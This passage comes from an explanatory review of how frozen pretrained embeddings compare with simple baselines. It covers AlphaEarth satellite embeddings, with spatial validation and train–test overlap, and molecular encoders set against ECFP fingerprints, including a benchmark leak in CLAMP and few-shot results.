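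The largest gap was in estimating monthly *evapotranspiration*, the water that passes from soil and plants into the air. AlphaEarth explained 58% of the variance (R² = 0.58), while no other method reached 0.2 and most did worse than predicting the average everywhere. The gap may overstate how much better AlphaEarth represents the land surface. Each label is one month's total, which depends heavily on the season, but SatCLIP and the two coordinate controls give the same vector for January and July. A control with coordinates and the calendar month would show how much of the 0.58 comes from the season alone. The labels are also the average output of several computer models that use Landsat images, so the test measures how well a method reproduces that average.

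The results were much closer for surface emissivity, a measure of how efficiently the ground radiates heat. AlphaEarth had an R² of 0.72, while MOSAIKS, which uses random filters, had 0.69.

AlphaEarth lost one comparison, the detection of land use change without labels. The method compares each place's vectors from the two years and reports a change if they differ by more than a threshold. AlphaEarth scored 71.4% and the ImageNet network 72.9%, but the margins of error are about two points each, so the two are practically tied. The ImageNet network did as well even though it was trained on ordinary photographs and used only the red, green and blue bands. With labels, AlphaEarth reached 79.3% on the same task, well ahead of the others.

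### Readouts and tuning

For each evaluation and method, Brown and colleagues reported the highest score from the three readouts. This makes the accuracies slightly optimistic but probably does not favour AlphaEarth, because taking the maximum of a larger number of noisy scores inflates the result more. The next-best score is the highest of up to 27 combinations of method and readout, while AlphaEarth's is the highest of three.

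They also tuned four of the competitors (composites, MOSAIKS, Clay and the ImageNet network) on the evaluations themselves, which again helps the competitors. Both advantages make the comparison stricter on AlphaEarth than it first appears.

The linear probe has no penalty on large weights, which is a serious handicap for long vectors and may have favoured AlphaEarth, whose vectors have only 64 numbers. The evaluation of land cover in the United States has 1,800 training labels. With that many labels, fitting the probe would add an error of about 0.04 times the noise variance for AlphaEarth and 1.3 times for a vector of 1,024 numbers, according to the exact formula from the worked example on least squares. That formula is for regression, so it is only a rough guide to these classifiers.

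The results for land cover change fit this explanation. MOSAIKS scored 72.0% with three nearest neighbours but close to chance with an unpenalised linear probe, so its features held useful information that the probe could not extract. The probe had only 600 training labels, and joining the vectors from the two years gave it 2,048 numbers per example.

It is hard to say how much a penalty would have narrowed the overall gap. The competitors could use kNN instead, and Brown and colleagues tried shorter versions of MOSAIKS, down to 64 numbers, without finding a better one. They chose simple readouts so that poorly tuned settings would not put any method at a disadvantage. A short vector that works without tuning helps users with few labels, but part of AlphaEarth's lead could come from the vector's length rather than its content.

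The public data also differ slightly from what Brown and colleagues tested. At least five of the 15 evaluations use vectors computed for a single date or month: evapotranspiration, American trees, European land cover and both sets of Canadian crops. The released vectors cover whole years, so those results do not apply to them directly. The release also comes from a later version of the encoder, trained on more data and with several bugs fixed.

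### Overlap between the training data and the test labels

Two of AlphaEarth's training sources are closely related to the labels in its evaluations, most clearly GBIF. The training text includes GBIF sightings of plants, animals and fungi from 2017 to 2023, with species names. In the American trees evaluation, the task is to predict a tree's genus, and the labels come from GBIF sightings over nearly the same period. A tree in the evaluation could also appear in the training text with its name.

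Brown and colleagues also gave priority to training sites where text was available, which makes overlap with the evaluation sites more likely. About 1.2 million of the proposed sites came from this step. They do not describe removing evaluation sites from the training data, and they do not report how many sites the two sets share. Google has published both sets of coordinates, so anyone could count the shared sites.

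The effect may well be small, because the text term has a weight of 0.001 in the loss, against 1 for reconstruction, and each combination of family, genus and species is limited to 1,000 sightings. But until someone repeats the evaluation without the shared sites, the result for American trees is weaker evidence than the others.

AlphaEarth's training on the National Land Cover Database (NLCD), which divides the United States into 16 classes, raises a different problem. Four of the evaluations use labels that human interpreters assigned to plots in the United States, with classes such as trees, water and developed land. These labels are separate from the NLCD, and only about 1% of randomly placed plots would fall inside a training site if the sites were spread evenly. But AlphaEarth was still trained to predict American land cover in similar categories, and most of its competitors were not.

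Brown and colleagues tested what each group of sources contributes. Land cover and land use results were best when the annotated sources were included, but adding radar and laser data produced larger gains. The map therefore helped, but it doesn't account for most of AlphaEarth's performance.

Independent tests also found that an update had made crop classification worse in the United States, which Brown and colleagues traced to NLCD. For the released version, they halved NLCD's weight and added a government map of American crops up to 2023 as another training target. Any test of the public vectors against that crop map for those years therefore uses data the encoder was trained to predict.

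### Spatial autocorrelation

Nearby places tend to be alike, a property called *spatial autocorrelation*, and this can make a model look better than it is. Suppose forest plots lie 1 km apart along a valley, and a coin toss decides whether each stretch of five plots is all old or all young. A model given only the coordinates copies the label of the nearest training plot.

If that plot is 1 km away, it belongs to the same stretch four times out of five. In the remaining cases, the copied label is right half the time, so accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. If every training plot is at least 5 km away, accuracy falls to 50%. In both cases, the model has learned nothing about what old forest looks like.

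A *semivariogram* measures how far the likeness extends. It is half the average squared difference between values z at places a distance h apart:

γ(h) = ½ · average of [z(s) − z(s + h)]².

If old plots count as 1 and young ones as 0, γ(h) for the valley is h/20 up to 5 km and 0.25 beyond that. The distance at which the curve levels off, here 5 km, is called the range.

Researchers deal with the problem by holding out whole areas for testing instead of scattered points. But training plots just outside a held-out area can still be very close to the test plots inside it. *Buffered validation* removes all training data within a chosen distance of the test area.

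Brown and colleagues kept most of their points at least 1.28 km apart, which may be well short of the range. This is less serious for their national and global tasks, where points are sparser. The 1,800 training points for land cover are spread over about 8 million square kilometres, so a typical test point is some 30 km from the nearest one. But climate and farming patterns can extend much further than that, and coordinates and elevation came second for oil palm, which suggests that location alone was informative there.

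### Old-growth forest in Romania

The most careful outside test is on old-growth forest, which shows minimal signs of past human disturbance. In *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*, Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026) studied 2,119 square kilometres of the Făgăraș Mountains, using forestry records to label 1,016 parcels as old-growth and 3,837 as other forest.

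Ratsakatika and colleagues gave every model six basic features describing the terrain and the distance to roads and footpaths. They then added one of three sets of satellite features: 22 conventional ones from Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2, AlphaEarth's 64 numbers, or the 128 numbers of TESSERA v2. TESSERA is an open encoder that processes a year of Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data for each 10-metre cell separately. The main readout was XGBoost, which sums the outputs of many small decision trees and is much more flexible than a linear probe.

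They divided the parcels into six areas and tested on each in turn. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of parcels flagged as old-growth that are old-growth, and recall is the share of old-growth parcels that the model finds. Random guessing would score 0.21, and a perfect model would score 1.

Without a buffer, TESSERA scored 0.84, 0.08 higher than either AlphaEarth or the conventional Sentinel features. With a 10 km buffer, its score fell to 0.73, and its lead narrowed to 0.04 over the Sentinel features (95% interval −0.01 to 0.11) and 0.03 over AlphaEarth (−0.04 to 0.10). AlphaEarth and the Sentinel features therefore scored about the same both times. Even with the buffer, adding any of the three sets to the basic features raised the score by at least 0.21, so satellite data was still useful.

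A buffer also reduces the amount of training data, which could lower the scores by itself. To check this, Ratsakatika and colleagues removed the same number of parcels at random. Losing half of the training parcels this way lowered the score by less than 0.04. The extra loss from removing nearby parcels stopped growing at a buffer of 8 to 10 km, and with a 9 km buffer, a model given only coordinates did no better than guessing. The semivariogram ranges were similar, at about 6.6 km for the labels and a median of 9.4 km for AlphaEarth's numbers.

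The buffered intervals are wide enough to include a TESSERA lead as large as the original one, so the study does not prove that the encoders are equal. Which score is more relevant also depends on the purpose. Someone filling gaps in a partly labelled region will have training parcels nearby, so the unbuffered score applies. Ratsakatika and colleagues used the unbuffered TESSERA model to map their own study area for this reason. The buffered result is a better guide for a new mountain range, and it gives little evidence for preferring either encoder to ordinary Sentinel features.

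Convolutional readouts that took in up to 7 by 7 cells scored lower than XGBoost with all three sets of satellite features, by 0.07 for AlphaEarth. Large readouts helped with DINOv3, but the surrounding cells may add little detail here because a gap between old trees is often smaller than two of these 10-metre cells.

### Farmland, biomass and restoration

Conventional features also did well in Morocco. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings Through Multi-Sensor Satellite Time-Series* (El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues, 2026) classified land cover and irrigation type using a survey of 10,383 fields. With the best readout, satellite measurements over time reached an accuracy of 0.93 for land cover and 0.87 for irrigation type, while AlphaEarth reached 0.91 and 0.85. The two-point gap is small given that AlphaEarth spares users the work of downloading,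 cleaning and aligning images from several satellites.

El Moussaoui and colleagues made land cover maps from three sets of features, and all had an overall accuracy of 0.85 or 0.86. But trees covered 14.6% of the area on the map made from single-date reflectance and 29.8% on the map made from AlphaEarth. This difference does not show up in the accuracy scores, so anyone estimating the total area of orchards would need to check the map against a random sample of places.

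The simplest competitors are vegetation indices. The best known, NDVI, is

(near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red).

Healthy leaves reflect most near-infrared light and absorb most red light. Leaves with a near-infrared reflectance of 0.50 and a red reflectance of 0.05 have an NDVI of 0.82, while bare soil with reflectances of 0.30 and 0.20 has an NDVI of 0.20. El Moussaoui and colleagues found that one of AlphaEarth's 64 numbers had a rank correlation of over 0.7 with NDVI, so the embedding holds much of the same information. NDVI may still be better for a small task that depends mainly on greenness.

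*Inferring Height from Earth Embeddings* (Hamoudzadeh, Belloni and Ravanelli, 2026) reviews several such comparisons. In one study of 13 square kilometres of Andean forest, vegetation indices outperformed AlphaEarth at estimating biomass, the mass of living plants. In another, AlphaEarth outperformed indices by up to five points at mapping land use over 19 square kilometres of Pakistan. Both areas are too small for either result to be a good guide to other regions.

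Crop yields are a harder test because the harvest varies from year to year. One study in the review used a single AlphaEarth vector per county and year to predict yields in the American Corn Belt. When tested on a year left out of training, the model explained 82.5% of the variance for corn and 81.4% for soybeans. However, it had been trained on the same counties in other years. Good soil and a favourable climate raise a county's yield every year, so each county's average yield in the other years would be an important baseline.

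In another of the reviewed studies, Ma and colleagues compared AlphaEarth with conventional methods on yields, tillage and cover crops in the United States. AlphaEarth was competitive for yields when the training data came from the same area, but according to Ratsakatika and colleagues, the conventional features transferred better to other areas. Transfer was also unreliable in a reviewed study of crop types. Accuracy was above 91% within Germany, northern Japan and Michigan, and a model trained in Japan reached 88% to 95% in Michigan. Transfer from Michigan to Japan failed, as did the other combinations.

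Hamoudzadeh and colleagues found a similar drop when they used AlphaEarth to estimate surface height in south-western France. Their better network explained 97% of the variance in the training area and 84% in a separate test area, where its typical error was about 16 metres. Elevation was one of AlphaEarth's training targets, so one would expect this task to suit it. They attribute the drop mainly to the test area's different mix of heights.

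In forest restoration, the choice of what is being predicted can favour an embedding. In *Characterizing Brazilian Atlantic Forest Restoration Outcomes with Geospatial AlphaEarth Embeddings*, Heiman (2026) examined 1,729 restoration sites in the state of São Paulo, keeping training and test sites in separate areas. AlphaEarth did no better than environmental data combined with vegetation indices at predicting the restoration method, such as planting the whole area or letting the forest regrow.

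AlphaEarth did clearly improve predictions of how closely a site would resemble mature secondary forest three years later. But Heiman measured the resemblance as the cosine similarity between the site's AlphaEarth vector and the average vector of the mature forest. A model given today's vector can calculate today's similarity exactly, and this is a good guide to the later similarity because forests change slowly. Models given other features have to estimate it indirectly, so the comparison favours AlphaEarth. Counts of trees or species on the ground would be a fairer target.

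### Fine-tuning an open encoder

Since Google has not released AlphaEarth's encoder, nobody outside the company can compare its frozen features with a fine-tuned version. The nearest substitute is OlmoEarth, for which the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has published the weights, code and training data. During pretraining, OlmoEarth is given satellite images with parts missing and predicts random projections of the missing pixels. Herzog and colleagues keep these projections fixed because training often collapsed when the targets were learned too.

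Herzog and colleagues compared the 90-million-weight OlmoEarth with AlphaEarth on five tasks. The table gives each encoder's better frozen result, from either kNN or a larger trained readout. Only the larger readout was available for the last two tasks.

| Task | Measure | AlphaEarth, frozen | OlmoEarth, frozen | OlmoEarth, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops in Nandi County, Kenya | Accuracy (%) | 66.0 | 66.2 | 82.2 |
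| Land cover in southern Kenya | Accuracy (%) | 81.0 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| Ecosystems in North Africa | Accuracy (%) | 61.2 | 61.1 | 62.4 |
| Moisture in living vegetation | Mean error (lower is better) | 23.1 | 19.9 | 17.9 |
| Solar farms | mIoU (%) | 77.5 | 84.8 | 86.7 |

Fine-tuned OlmoEarth beat AlphaEarth on all five tasks, but the reason varied by task. For crops in Nandi, the two frozen encoders tied, and fine-tuning OlmoEarth added 16 points. For solar farms, frozen OlmoEarth already had most of the advantage. The ecosystem results were so close that the choice of model hardly matters.

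Comparing frozen OlmoEarth with fine-tuned OlmoEarth is more informative about frozen features in general. Fine-tuning beat the best frozen result on all five tasks, but the gain was fairly small on four of them. The datasets have between about 1,500 and 41,000 labelled examples, so these results are weak evidence for how the two approaches would compare for a user with only a few dozen.

Changing the readout could also reverse the ranking of the frozen encoders. In Nandi, OlmoEarth led by 10.6 points with kNN, while AlphaEarth led by 3.1 points with the larger readout.

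Herzog and colleagues have a rival product, and they took the five tasks from organisations that work with them. Google was also testing its own product when it built the 15 evaluations for AlphaEarth. So were TESSERA's developers, who reported an error of 12.2 metres for tree height in a small area of Borneo, against 16.1 for AlphaEarth. In each case the developer's own encoder came out ahead. The teams are not purely rivals, since Evan Shelhamer co-wrote both the AlphaEarth and OlmoEarth papers.

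Cost limited the comparison to five tasks. Herzog and colleagues estimate that exporting AlphaEarth vectors from Google's platform would cost about $290 for 100,000 patches of 32 by 32 cells. Because the features are precomputed, users don't have to run an encoder, but they still have to pay for large exports.

AlphaEarth's use of yearly vectors may explain its weak result on vegetation moisture. Plants can dry out within weeks, while a yearly vector combines wet and dry periods. OlmoEarth takes up to 12 monthly images and can use the months most relevant to the task. Even the same network trained from scratch had a lower error than AlphaEarth on this task, 20.5 against 23.1, though it did worse on crops in Nandi.

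## Molecules: pretrained embeddings against a chemical fingerprint

Simple satellite features often performed about as well as pretrained ones, and in chemistry simple features are even harder to outperform. The standard choice is the *extended-connectivity fingerprint* (ECFP), which lists the small groups of atoms in a molecule. It has no trained weights and takes a fraction of a second to compute.

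*Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (Praski, Adamczyk and Czech, 2025) is the broadest test. In the latest version, the researchers compare 24 pretrained neural networks with four fingerprints on 25 classification datasets. They rate only one network, CheMeleon, better than the ECFP fingerprint. In an earlier version, that network was CLAMP, but its lead turned out to come from data leakage.

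### How ECFP turns a molecule into numbers

1-Propanol (CH₃–CH₂–CH₂–OH), for example, is a chain of three carbon atoms ending in an oxygen. ECFP does not count hydrogens as separate atoms, so it treats the molecule as having four atoms and three bonds.

The first step gives each atom a whole number, its *identifier*. A hash function computes it from properties such as the element, the charge and the number of attached hydrogens. The function always returns the same number for the same input, and it spreads different inputs over the possible numbers more or less at random. The two CH₂ carbons have the same properties, so they get the same identifier.

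The next step widens each atom's neighbourhood by one bond. The algorithm hashes an atom's identifier, its neighbours' identifiers and the types of the bonds between them into a new identifier. The two CH₂ carbons now have different identifiers, because only one is next to the oxygen. Repeating the step extends each neighbourhood to two bonds, where ECFP usually stops.

| Radius in bonds | Neighbourhoods | Identifiers added |
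|---|---|---|
| 0 | CH₃; CH₂ (twice); OH | 3 |
| 1 | CH₃–CH₂; CH₃–CH₂–CH₂; CH₂–CH₂–OH; CH₂–OH | 4 |
| 2 | The whole molecule | 1 |

At radius 2, both CH₂ carbons have the whole molecule as their neighbourhood, and ECFP keeps only one copy. The two end atoms' neighbourhoods cover three atoms each, but the same groups already appeared at radius 1, so ECFP drops them too. That leaves eight different identifiers, one of which occurs twice.

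The last step fits the identifiers into a vector of fixed length, often 2,048 numbers. An identifier's position is the remainder after dividing it by 2,048. Identifiers 10,000 and 12,048 would both go to position 1,808, for example, and the vector can't distinguish groups of atoms that collide in this way. The binary version of ECFP records only whether a position is occupied, while the count version records how often, so it has a 2 for the CH₂ groups in propanol. Praski and colleagues use the count version as their main baseline because it holds more information.

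ECFP doesn't record how groups of atoms more than a few bonds apart are arranged, or which groups are similar. Replacing a chlorine atom with bromine often changes a molecule's behaviour only a little, but it gives every neighbourhood that contains the atom an unrelated identifier. An encoder pretrained on millions of molecules could in principle learn that chlorine and bromine are alike.

### The comparison on 25 datasets

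The datasets cover properties such as whether a molecule damages the liver or passes from the blood into the brain. Praski and colleagues froze every encoder, extracted one vector per molecule and used the same readouts and tuning for all the vectors. This design follows the frozen tests of image encoders and prevents a model from winning because someone tuned its readout more carefully.

Some encoders are graph neural networks, which treat atoms as points and bonds as links. Each layer passes information from an atom to its neighbours. Graph transformers let any two atoms exchange information directly. Other encoders read molecules as text in SMILES notation, in which 1-propanol is CCCO.

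Praski and colleagues split each dataset by *scaffold*, which is a molecule's ring systems and the chains that link them, without the side groups. All molecules with the same scaffold go into either training or testing. A random split would put close relatives of many test molecules in the training set, but chemists usually want predictions for new families of molecules. The scaffold split doesn't fully separate similar molecules, since two scaffolds that differ by a single atom count as different.

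### A model of wins, ties and losses

With 28 methods and 25 datasets, some method will lead on some dataset by luck. A mean score can hide this, and so can a mean rank, which ignores the size of the differences. Praski and colleagues therefore use the *Bayesian Bradley–Terry model*, which works much like the rating system in chess. Each method i has an unknown ability βᵢ, and the probability that it beats method j on a dataset is

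P(i beats j) = exp(βᵢ) / [exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(βᵢ − βⱼ))].

If the abilities are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 0.5 gives 62%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. The probability depends only on the difference between the abilities, so the model fixes their sum at zero. It also uses a prior that clusters abilities around zero, which moderates extreme estimates. The output is a range of plausible values for each ability.

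If two methods score within a small margin of each other on a dataset, the model records a tie and gives each half a win. Against ECFP, CheMeleon had 12 wins, 11 ties and 2 losses, which counts as 17.5 wins out of 25, or 70%. Leaving out the ties would give 12 out of 14, or 86%, so the margin for a tie has a large effect on the result. An earlier version of the paper reported this margin inconsistently, as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

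A *region of practical equivalence* is a range of win probabilities close enough to 50% that the choice between two methods hardly matters. Under that earlier version's protocol, two methods are equivalent if the model assigns at least a 95% probability to the win probability being inside the range. One method is better if its average estimated win probability is above the range, and any other result is inconclusive. "Better" therefore requires less evidence than "equivalent", because an average just above the range is enough even if the estimate is very uncertain.

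The width of the range is a judgement. Wainer, who proposed the model for comparing algorithms, suggested 45% to 55%. The earlier version used 35% to 65% in its main analysis and 25% to 75% in its supplement. CheMeleon's raw share of 70% is above the main analysis's range but inside the supplement's. The full model also uses each method's results against all the others, so its estimate can differ from the raw share, but a lead of this size is clearly open to dispute.

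Two encoders that are both equivalent to ECFP may still differ from each other. Suppose ECFP has an ability of 0.5 and the two encoders have abilities of 0 and 1. ECFP beats the weaker encoder 62% of the time and loses to the stronger one 62% of the time, so both pairs fall inside the 35% to 65% range for equivalence. But the stronger encoder beats the weaker one 73% of the time.

An ordinary significance test can't establish that two methods are equivalent. If one method beats another on 7 of 10 datasets, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.34, which is not significant. But the 95% interval for the win probability runs from about 35% to 93%, so ten datasets are too few to tell whether the methods are equal or one is far better. With enough data, even a difference of little practical use can be significant. Winning 540 of 1,000 comparisons gives a p-value of about 0.01, though the estimated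 chance of winning is only 54%.

The Bradley–Terry model treats all 9,450 pairwise results from 28 methods on 25 datasets as independent. But because the results share the same 25 datasets, one unusual dataset affects hundreds of them. The stated probabilities, many of them close to 100% in the earlier version, are therefore probably too extreme.

It also ignores how much a method wins by. Praski and colleagues also use a *hierarchical t-test*, which takes the size of the differences into account. For each dataset, it estimates the true difference between two methods from their score differences over repeated splits, allowing for the overlap between splits. In fivefold cross-validation, for instance, any two training sets share three quarters of their examples, so the five results carry less information than five independent ones would. The test also assumes that the true differences on all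 the datasets come from one common distribution, which pulls noisy estimates towards the overall average.

As an example, suppose an encoder leads by 6 points on a small dataset, with a standard error of 4. Across datasets, its true leads average 1 point with a standard deviation of 2. If all the distributions are normal, the best estimate weights each source by the inverse of its variance:

(6/16 + 1/4) / (1/16 + 1/4) = 2 points.

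Most of the 6-point lead was probably due to chance, which matters in chemistry because many datasets are small. Several in the earlier version had fewer than 700 molecules.

### One encoder ahead of ECFP

CheMeleon's mean AUC over the 25 datasets was 82.13%, 1.15 points above ECFP's 80.98%. At least one model clearly beat ECFP on six datasets, none beat it on eight, and the results on the other 11 were inconclusive. At least half of CheMeleon's 12 wins were therefore too small or too uncertain to show a clear improvement on those datasets. The average gain from pretraining is real but modest, and it may not carry over to a new project's data.

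Size did not make up the difference for other encoders. In the earlier version, ChemFM, a text-based network with 3 billion weights, had a mean AUC of 78.3%, compared with 79.9% for ECFP. Graph neural networks had most of the lowest scores, which is a little surprising because their input is the same graph of atoms and bonds that ECFP uses.

ECFP also takes far less computation than the pretrained encoders, including several transformers in the earlier version that were practically equivalent to it. Some encoders, such as GEM, also need the three-dimensional shape of each molecule, which itself takes heavy computation to estimate. Praski and colleagues found that GEM, GraphFP and GraphMVP took a lot of engineering work to run and then performed poorly. A company that screens millions of molecules therefore has good reason to choose the fingerprint when an encoder performs practically the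 same.

### The leak in CLAMP

CLAMP looked like a much stronger case for pretraining. It combines three fingerprints in a small network, which learns to match molecules with written descriptions of laboratory tests (*assays*). A molecule-assay pair is positive if the molecule was active in the assay and negative otherwise. In the earlier version, CLAMP had a mean AUC of 82.6%, 2.7 points above ECFP, and it won or nearly won on 14 of the 25 datasets.

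Praski and colleagues later found that labels from the benchmark had leaked into CLAMP's pretraining. When they retrained it without the leak, it fell below ECFP. CLAMP's earlier lead had been more than twice as large as CheMeleon's is now. A 2026 conference abstract by Praski and colleagues under the same title still gives the older result, naming CLAMP as the only significant winner.

The scaffold split could not prevent this because it only keeps test molecules out of the readout's training data, and CLAMP had already learned from the assay results. If the pretraining data listed a test molecule as active in an assay, its embedding can reflect that activity, and the readout only has to learn which direction in the embedding corresponds to "active". Freezing the encoder doesn't prevent this either, because the information is already in its weights.

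CheMeleon can't have leaked labels in this way, because its pretraining targets are calculated from each molecule's structure, without laboratory results. It may have trained on some of the test molecules, but those targets would not have included whether the molecules are toxic.

A milder overlap can occur when the encoder was pretrained on molecules similar to the benchmark's, but without their labels. Money-Kyrle, Dablander and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints*, tested the effect of this overlap by removing pretraining molecules that resembled the benchmark molecules too closely. They measured resemblance by Tanimoto similarity, the number of fingerprint positions that two molecules share divided by the number that either occupies. Allowing closer resemblance did not consistently improve the scores.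 For their method at least, leaked labels seem to be a bigger concern than similar molecules in the pretraining data.

### Why predicting descriptors helps

Burns, Zalte and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors*, trained CheMeleon on 1 million molecules chosen at random from the public database PubChem. For each molecule, the network predicts 1,613 *descriptors*, quantities that the software package Mordred calculates by fixed rules. Some are counts of common chemical groups. Others summarise the whole graph, such as the Wiener index, which adds up the shortest distances between all pairs of atoms. In 1-propanol, three pairs are one bond apart, two pairs are two bonds apart and one pair is three bonds apart, so the index is 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 10.

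The encoder is a graph neural network with 8.7 million weights. It updates each atom's representation with information from the atom's surroundings in six rounds, then averages over the atoms to produce an embedding of 2,048 numbers. A second network, used only during pretraining, predicts the descriptors from the embedding. The loss leaves out a random 85% of the descriptors at each step to discourage overfitting.

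Burns and colleagues chose descriptors as the prediction target because they take little compute to calculate and are nearly free of noise. Predicting them has no direct use, since Mordred computes them exactly. But measurements vary between laboratories and cover few molecules, while quantum simulations take a lot of compute and can have systematic errors. Descriptors also cover properties of the whole molecule that affect how a drug is absorbed, such as size and estimates of how readily it dissolves in fat, whereas a model can often fill in a hidden symbol in a SMILES string from only the grammar of the notation and the nearby atoms.

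The text-based encoder ChemBERTa provides a cleaner test because its developers pretrained some versions to predict descriptors and others to predict hidden symbols. In the earlier results of Praski and colleagues, the descriptor versions had a mean AUC 3.5 to 6.6 points higher than the hidden-symbol versions pretrained on the same number of molecules. MolBERT, another of the better encoders, learned to predict both hidden symbols and 200 calculated properties.

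Pretraining a model to predict chemical features is not enough by itself for its embeddings to match ECFP. GROVER learned to predict functional groups, and GEM's training included predicting fingerprint bits, but both scored well below ECFP. The models differ too much in design and training data to say why.

Even if the best encoders learn to reproduce handcrafted quantities, Burns and colleagues' results are some evidence that those quantities would not do as well without the encoder. A small network trained directly on the Mordred descriptors won on 10 of 28 benchmarks from the Polaris collection, while CheMeleon won on 21. But the researchers fine-tuned CheMeleon for each task, so this is little evidence about its frozen features. A fairer test would give the same random forest either the descriptors or the frozen embedding.

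A random forest on fingerprints and a few descriptors won on 19 of the 28 benchmarks, almost as many as CheMeleon. Burns and colleagues counted a model as a winner if a significance test could not distinguish it from the best one, so nearly every model can win on a noisy benchmark. The differences were clearer on a second collection, MoleculeACE, where CheMeleon won on 29 of 30 benchmarks and the random forest on 15.

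MoleculeACE contains many *activity cliffs*, pairs of similar molecules with very different activity. CheMeleon tends to embed similar structures close together, and Burns and colleagues think this made such pairs harder to separate even with fine-tuning. The pairs are probably even harder to separate with a frozen encoder, because the readout can't move their embeddings apart.

### The readout can reverse the ranking

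The earlier version of Praski and colleagues' paper reports results for each method with three readouts. The table gives the mean AUC in percent, and the last column uses the best readout for each dataset. R-MAT is a graph transformer.

| Features | kNN | Random forest | Logistic regression | Best for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECFP, counts | 71.9 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 79.9 |
| R-MAT | 76.8 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 80.8 |
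| MolBERT | 76.8 | 80.2 | 79.0 | 80.5 |
| ChemBERTa, pretrained on 10 million molecules | 76.6 | 78.8 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| ChemFM, 3 billion weights | 72.7 | 74.5 | 78.0 | 78.3 |

With kNN, all four pretrained encoders beat ECFP, three of them by almost 5 points. With a random forest, ECFP gains 7.6 points and nearly catches up with R-MAT and MolBERT. Each tree in a forest can pick out the few groups of atoms that matter and ignore the rest, whereas kNN distances depend on every position in the vector, including hundreds irrelevant to the task. Embeddings are therefore more attractive for searching a database for similar molecules, where there are no labels to train a forest. For prediction with labels, a comparison that uses only kNN would make pretraining look much better than it is.

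Money-Kyrle and colleagues found cases where embeddings did better than fingerprints. They trained graph networks to predict ECFP, then used the networks' embeddings as features. With boosted decision trees as the readout, the embeddings beat three kinds of fixed fingerprint on five of six tasks from the company Biogen, such as predicting how fast the liver clears a drug. The team tested on clusters of molecules unlike those in the training set. They repeated fivefold cross-validation 200 times, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

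On two other tasks, including predicting how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, the best fingerprint beat the embedding when both were used with the same boosted trees. With kernel ridge regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training molecules, the embedding did better on both tasks. Trees split on one number at a time, which suits a fingerprint where each position stands for a group of atoms, but the useful information in an embedding is often spread over many numbers.

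On the Biogen data, the pretrained networks beat untrained ones with random weights on only three of the six tasks. On two rat tasks, an untrained network did about as well if it used the same vocabulary of atom groups, and on binding to human blood proteins the untrained networks did better. Some of the pretrained networks' lead over fingerprints evidently came from their design and vocabulary rather than from pretraining.

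### Ten to a thousand labels

The usual argument for pretraining is that labelled molecules are scarce, since a laboratory may measure only a few dozen compounds before it must choose the next ones. In *The Few-Shot Unreliability of Molecular Foundation Models* (2026), Wijaya and Babaei tested this argument with three pretrained models on nine regression tasks from the OpenADMET project, which collects data on how the body handles drugs. They varied the training set from 10 to 1,000 molecules.

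The frozen embeddings did worse than Morgan fingerprints, the family that includes ECFP, at every training size, and the gap grew with more labels. This differs from the least squares example at the start, where compact frozen features did better with few labels and lost that lead as labels increased.

At small sizes, Wijaya and Babaei recovered most of the gap with *partial least squares* (PLS). Principal component analysis, a common way to shorten a vector, keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most and ignores the labels. PLS looks for directions that vary together with the label. If X is the matrix of embeddings and y the vector of labels, both with their averages subtracted, its first direction is proportional to

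Xᵀy.

Each number in the embedding is thus weighted by its covariance with the label. The recovery indicates that the embeddings held useful information, but an ordinary regression could not separate it from the many irrelevant directions.

A made-up example shows why PLS can't solve the problem when labels are extremely scarce. Suppose the label has a standard deviation of 1. One direction has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to the label, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the label. Their true covariances with the label are 0 and 0.8. In a sample of n molecules, the unrelated direction has a chance correlation of roughly 1/√n with the label, so its covariance is about 10/√n. That is 3.2 with 10 labels, 1.0 with 100 and 0.3 with 1,000. The useful direction clearly gets the larger weight only with 1,000 labels.

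At the smallest training set sizes, no representation, fingerprints included, did better than predicting the training average for every molecule. The pretrained models gave no useful signal with fewer than 100 labels. A laboratory with 20 measurements would probably gain more from measuring additional compounds than from changing its features.

The fingerprints' lead grew as labels were added. A shortage of labels can't fully explain that lead, because the error it causes should shrink with more labels. The embeddings probably lack some of the detail that fingerprints keep, or hold it in a form that the regression can't use even with 1,000 labels.

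### Combining an embedding with a fingerprint

An embedding that predicts less accurately than a fingerprint may still contain information the fingerprint lacks. Kulczykowski and Łabędzki (2026) tested this in *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA*, using about 41,000 molecules labelled for whether they stop HIV from replicating. They pretrained a graph transformer on 2.9 million molecules without labels. They trained it to bring the embedding of a fragment close to that of the whole molecule, with an additional loss to keep the embeddings spread out.

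With a random forest, the frozen 128-number embedding had an AUC of 0.788 on new scaffolds, compared with 0.807 for a 2,048-bit fingerprint and 0.665 for the same encoder with random weights. Since guessing gives 0.5, pretraining accounts for a little under half of the embedding's lead over chance, and the untrained network accounts for the rest. Fine-tuning gave 0.722, about the same as training from scratch (0.717) and well below the frozen features with a forest. The fine-tuned network used a different readout, so its lower score doesn't mean that fine-tuning damaged the encoder, but freezing was plainly not why the embedding trailed the fingerprint.

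Joining the two vectors works badly because a tree in a random forest considers only a random sample of columns at each split, by default about the square root of the total. The joined vector has 2,176 columns, so a tree considers about 47 at each split, of which fewer than three on average come from the embedding. Only around 32 of the embedding's dimensions are informative, so the sample contains less than one informative embedding column on average.

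Kulczykowski and Łabędzki therefore used a 1,024-bit fingerprint, shortened the embedding with principal component analysis, and limited each split to a tenth of the columns.

| Features | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained embedding, 32 numbers | 0.769 | 0.789 |
| Fingerprint, 1,024 bits | 0.845 | 0.803 |
| Fingerprint + 32 numbers from the pretrained encoder | 0.847 | 0.830 |
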